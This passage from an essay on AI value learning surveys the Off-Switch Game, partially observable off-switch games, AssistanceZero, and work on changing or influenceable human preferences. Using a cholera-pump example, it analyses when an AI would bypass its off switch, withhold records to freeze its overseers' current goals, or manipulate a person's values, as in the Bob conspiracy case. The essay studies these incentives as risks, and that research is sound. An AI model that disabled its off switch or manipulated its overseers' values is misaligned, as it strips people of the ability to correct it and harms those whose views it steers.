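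The candidates aren't really people with competing claims, though. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes matching one person's preferences from aggregating those of several people, and this is a case of matching. As Fallenstein and Stiennon point out, an agent that is unsure about its values can look for more information, whereas a society whose members have conflicting interests can't discover which of them is "right". In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley takes the earlier worry about incommensurable values further and argues from impossibility theorems in ethics that an AI shouldn't have a single utility function.

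### Learning from the person while acting

The AI can avoid the problem of scale if it can find out which candidate is right. Suppose asking does no harm and the council will truthfully say whether it minds the smell itself. Then the best plan under both candidates, however we scale them, is to ask first, then burn tar if the council does mind the smell and close the pump if it doesn't. If people die while the AI waits for an answer, it has to weigh the candidates against each other again.

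An *assistance game* builds this kind of learning into the AI's task. The person and the AI act in the same world and share a reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the AI's actions, and θ is the person's goal. Only the person knows θ. The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaging over what θ might be. (The designers supply the common scale when they write R.) The AI keeps learning from what the person does, so it can gain by asking a question, waiting or noticing a correction. Its reward also depends on the person's real goal and not on their approval.

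*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple game of this kind to study whether an AI would let people turn it off. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the AI is considering closing the pump, and that the council will burn tar if the AI is off. Suppose also that the council accepts the AI's forecasts and knows its own mind. Compared with burning tar, the results are:

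| The AI's move | If the council minds the smell | If it cares only about deaths | Average at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pump at once | −14 | +26 | +6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 0 | +26 | +13 |

Waiting is best because the council will stop the AI only when closing the pump would be a mistake. In general, if U is the value of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This can't be less than zero or the average of U, so the AI never has a reason to disable the switch.

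### When deference runs out

The advantage of waiting over acting is 14(1 − p) points. It shrinks as the AI becomes surer that the council cares only about deaths, and at p = 0.99 it is only 0.14. Even a small drawback to waiting can then outweigh it. For example, if the council makes the wrong decision 5% of the time and p is 0.95, waiting is worth 23.4 points and acting at once is worth 24. An AI that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring when it has little left to learn.

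An AI that is certain what someone wants may still need an off switch, because it can be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions the argument that an AI that knows exactly what someone wants doesn't need one, because it will do what they want anyway, but this assumes the AI is right. Suppose the true smell penalty is 40 points, but all the AI's candidates put it below 26. Closing the pump then beats burning tar under every candidate, so the AI expects no benefit from waiting. If the council reaches for the switch, the AI can explain this only as a mistake. More data will make it more certain of whichever wrong candidate fits best.

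The designers could give the AI a broader list of candidate values. Suppose they add one with a probability of 1%, in which closing the pump is 1,000 points worse than burning tar. This lowers the value of acting at once by about 10 points but hardly affects the value of waiting. It helps as long as the candidate keeps its probability, but ordinary evidence may reduce that before the one decision where it matters. The size of the effect also depends on how large a loss the designers choose. They could instead make the AI obey the switch whatever it believes about the council's values. I think this is safer, but it gives up the attraction of the original result, that the AI would have its own reason to leave the switch alone.

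### When the AI and the person know different things

The calculation also depends on the council accepting the AI's forecasts. The council in the original example thinks the pump has nothing to do with cholera, so it would always switch the AI off. Waiting is then worth nothing, and closing the pump at once is worth 40p − 14. An AI whose only objective is to serve the council would therefore bypass the switch if p were above 0.35.

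*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even when the person is perfectly rational. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs. The AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

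| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The person and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person would agree to this in advance, even though they cannot stop the AI half the time.

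Giving the person more information can lead the AI to consult them less often. In a second version, the operating system can be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the AI should always wait, for an average payoff of 1. When the person sees the whole number, the AI should run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Because the AI now waits only with the other type, the person can infer the type of code when it waits, and the extra digit lets them use that information. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the AI less information or let it send more messages.

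If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, and if it already knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a shared goal and no downside to asking the person for feedback. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original result also needs this last assumption. Garber and colleagues' examples are deliberately small, so they show that these incentives can arise but not how often real systems would have them.

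### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. A person and an AI can both place and break blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the person sees the blueprint of a house. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

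PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, performed poorly. Early in training, most of the AI's guesses about an unknown house were wrong, so it mainly learned not to build. Even after the researchers adjusted the training, it built only 7% of the house. They also tried rewarding the AI only for blocks it placed itself, but warned that this could be dangerous because the AI might earn more reward by preventing the person from building.

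AssistanceZero separates inferring a person's goal from acting on it. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

The researchers compared it with two imitators. One predicted the builder's next actions and took them when it was confident. The other had further training on recordings of an expert assistant. All three worked with a simulated person on houses they had not seen in training:

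| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the better-trained imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often inferred the mistake and removed the rest.

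The assistants' performance depended heavily on the model of human behaviour used to train them. Models that planned nearly optimally finished 99–100% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, and predicted real people's actions poorly. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but finished only about 40% of the house, because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation and planning and finished about 75%.

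This is good evidence that an AI can act usefully while uncertain among an enormous number of goals. The case is favourable, however, because the player and the AI have the same concept of a block, the training houses show the AI what people tend to build, and the AI had no off switch to disable. The researchers did not compare it with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply to this game. They argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive evaluators, but Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Emmons and colleagues that an AI in such a game can still gain by tampering with what the person sees.

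### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The players' blueprints stayed the same throughout, but most people's goals change. How much this matters depends on which goals the AI is trying to learn. Christiano's Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes. An *ambitious* value learner infers what someone wants in the very long run, so that it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow. A *narrow* one infers the subgoals they are pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

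Christiano thought the ambitious version looked very hard. It requires learning people's preferences on matters where they are unsure or inconsistent, such as population ethics, and there may be no single answer to find. The narrow version seems more manageable but may not be enough, since a very capable AI could make long-term plans that no person would think of. He defended it by arguing that people's ordinary subgoals include staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and working out what they want. An AI that served these goals could be very powerful and still leave people to settle the harder questions themselves.

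Taylor noted that how an AI models human behaviour affects which goals it infers. An AI that models people as picking subgoals and then pursuing those will tend to infer a higher-level goal, such as getting a job. An AI that models them as pursuing their goal directly may infer that they want to fill in a particular application form.

### The incentive to freeze today's goal

Narrow goals change often, and an AI that maximises today's goal has a reason to prevent the change. Suppose the council holds U_smell today but will adopt U_deaths next month, and that the AI will then close the pump. Closing the pump scores 14 points lower on U_smell than burning tar. An AI that maximises U_smell would therefore sacrifice up to 14 points to stop the council from changing its mind, perhaps by withholding the burial register. Updating the goal every month doesn't remove the incentive, because the AI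 still acts on the old goal until the update.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this general conflict between following present values and learning future ones, and presents an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to manipulate the learning process. The AI here could be made indifferent by crediting it with 14 points whenever the council changes its mind, so that it gains nothing by preventing the change. But it would also have no reason to stop somebody else from manipulating the council.

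Taylor proposed relying on people's preference for their own autonomy. People study moral philosophy even though it may change their moral opinions, which is a bad result by their current opinions. She attributed this to their wish to remain free to revise their goals. If the AI's inferred U_H included that wish, and interfering with the council's thinking lowered U_H by more than 14 points, the AI would leave the register alone. Human values could then rest on a series of temporary goals with no final goal, where people at each stage normally trust the goals they will adopt next. Taylor liked this idea but had no concrete model of it.

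Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to learn autonomy as a separate concept. People don't lock in their current goals, so any set of preferences that predicts their behaviour well won't favour locking in those goals either. An AI that got this wrong would probably get many other things wrong too. Taylor came to agree that a system which correctly learned abstract human preferences would also learn this one. She still thought that a simple model of autonomy might help researchers design AI systems that accept correction.

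Christiano's argument is convincing for situations like those in the data, but people rarely have the means to freeze their own goals. A commenter on his essay imagined someone who wants to make himself permanently certain that God exists but can't, and who later decides it would have been a bad idea. His behaviour would look like that of a person who values an open mind. An AI that could give him that certainty would face a situation unlike any in which he had been observed.

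### Preferences that the AI can influence

If freezing today's values is wrong, the AI could instead try to please the person as they are at each moment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show what can go wrong with this, using a model in which the person's reward function depends on a changing mental state that the AI's actions can affect.

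In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. His ratings total 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, while leaving him alone scores 0. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

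Judging everything by Bob's initial values protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and pull him back if he loses interest. Using initial values can also lead the AI to change someone in a way that makes them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that maximises his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step as a poet is worth −10 by his new values.

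They compare eight objectives and find a problem with each:

| What the AI maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Ratings by the person's values at each moment | It can pay to change the values |
| Ratings by their final values | Any influence is acceptable if they approve afterwards |
| Ratings by their initial values | Present values become locked in |
| Ratings by the values they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those values |
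| Ratings at each moment, with no influence on values allowed | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| The immediate rating only | Favours clickbait, and ignores later harm |
| Ratings by one "correct" set of values | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Improvements that every set of values accepts | Often only inaction qualifies |

Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem. A recommendation system that plans only one step ahead may show clickbait, while one that plans further may account for the loss of users' trust. But a longer horizon also gives the AI time to make up for what it loses by changing people, as it did with Bob.

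Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers don't. An AI might move the council from U_smell to U_deaths by teaching it bacteriology or by flattering its members for months. Both methods could produce the same scores before and after, so the scores can't show which kind of influence was acceptable. These are toy examples, and they assume that the AI knows every set of values the person could come to hold and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

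The last objective in the table is their own proposal. A policy qualifies if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of values the person could reach. The AI then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy outscores under one set of values without scoring lower under another. The rule compares scores only within each set of values, so it needs no common scale. In Bob's case, it leaves only inaction. For the council, if inaction means doing nothing, the rule excludes flushing the cesspools but allows both burning tar and closing the pump, and gives no way to choose between them. If inaction means leaving the council to its usual habits, closing the pump scores 6 points lower than inaction on U_smell, so the rule doesn't allow the AI to simply close it, even though this would save 26 more lives per thousand than burning tar.
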